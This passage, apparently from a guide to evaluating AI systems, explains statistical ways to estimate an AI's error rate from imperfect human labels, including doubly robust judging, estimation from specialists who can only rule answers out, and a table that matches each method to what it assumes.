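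The method depends on accurate expert labels and on a sample that follows the plan. The sample will depart from the plan if experts skip the longest documents or decline cases outside their field. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) presents an estimator for such samples. It is valid if either its model of the missing ratings or its model of which raters and items are missing is good enough. In the paper's simulations, intervals from prediction-powered methods often missed the true value when the rated sample was unrepresentative. The doubly robust estimator did better, but it still requires a record of the characteristics that affect the ratings.

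### Experts who can only rule answers out

For some tasks, no expert can say whether an output is right. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient does not have heart disease without knowing what the patient does have. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate accuracy from judgments that rule out an option, when each question has a fixed number of options and each option has its own specialist.

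For each question, the evaluator picks one specialist at random and asks whether the answer is theirs. A "yes" reveals the right answer, and a "no" rules out one wrong option. Among questions with a "no", the ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong ones. If the AI system chose a wrong option, the specialist therefore rules out that same option with probability 1/(K − 1). Each conflict between the AI system and a specialist stands for K − 1 errors:

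ε̂ = (K − 1) × the share of AI answers that a specialist has ruled out.

This is inverse-probability weighting again, with a detection probability of 1/(K − 1), which the evaluator knows from the design and doesn't have to measure. With four options and 1,000 ruled-out answers, a system with a 5% error rate makes about 50 errors, and about 17 of them conflict with a specialist. Multiplying 17 by 3 gives an estimate of 51 errors, or 5.1%.

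The estimate needs more labels than an ordinary audit, by a factor of 1 + (K − 2)/A, where K is the number of answer options and A is the system's accuracy. With four options and 95% accuracy, the factor is about 3.1. It was about 70 for a task of sorting Japanese financial reports into 16 industries, where the system was right about 20% of the time. The evaluator can reduce the uncertainty by combining the "no" answers with the "yes" answers. On a set of medical abstracts, this lowered the standard deviation of the estimate from about 0.96 to 0.73 points.

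Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama generated the specialists' answers from known correct answers, so their experiments don't show how reliable real specialists would be. The method also requires a fixed list of options, so it can't be used for most written work.

### Choosing a method

| What the evaluator has | What the evaluator must assume | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections and a plausible range for q | The range contains the average catch rate, and false corrections are negligible | Bounds on the error rate |
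| Corrections and planted errors | Planted errors are as hard to catch as real ones, and false corrections are negligible | Divide the correction rate by q |
| Corrections, planted errors and many outputs known to be right | Reviewers treat the test items like real outputs | Rogan–Gladen |
| Two separate reviews of the same outputs | The reviewers are independent among errors with the same features, and false corrections are negligible | Capture–recapture |
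| Corrections and trusted experts | The experts are right, and they check a random sample | Expert audit |
| An AI judge and expert labels on a random sample | The experts are right | PPI++ |
| An AI judge and a calibration set with a different error rate | The judge's catch and false-alarm rates are the same in both sets | Rogan–Gladen |
| Automated labels, expert labels and a question about where errors occur | The experts are right, and the sampling probabilities are known | Design-based supervised learning |
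| Specialists who can only rule answers out | The options are fixed, the specialists are right, and the evaluator picks them at random | Estimation from ruled-out answers |
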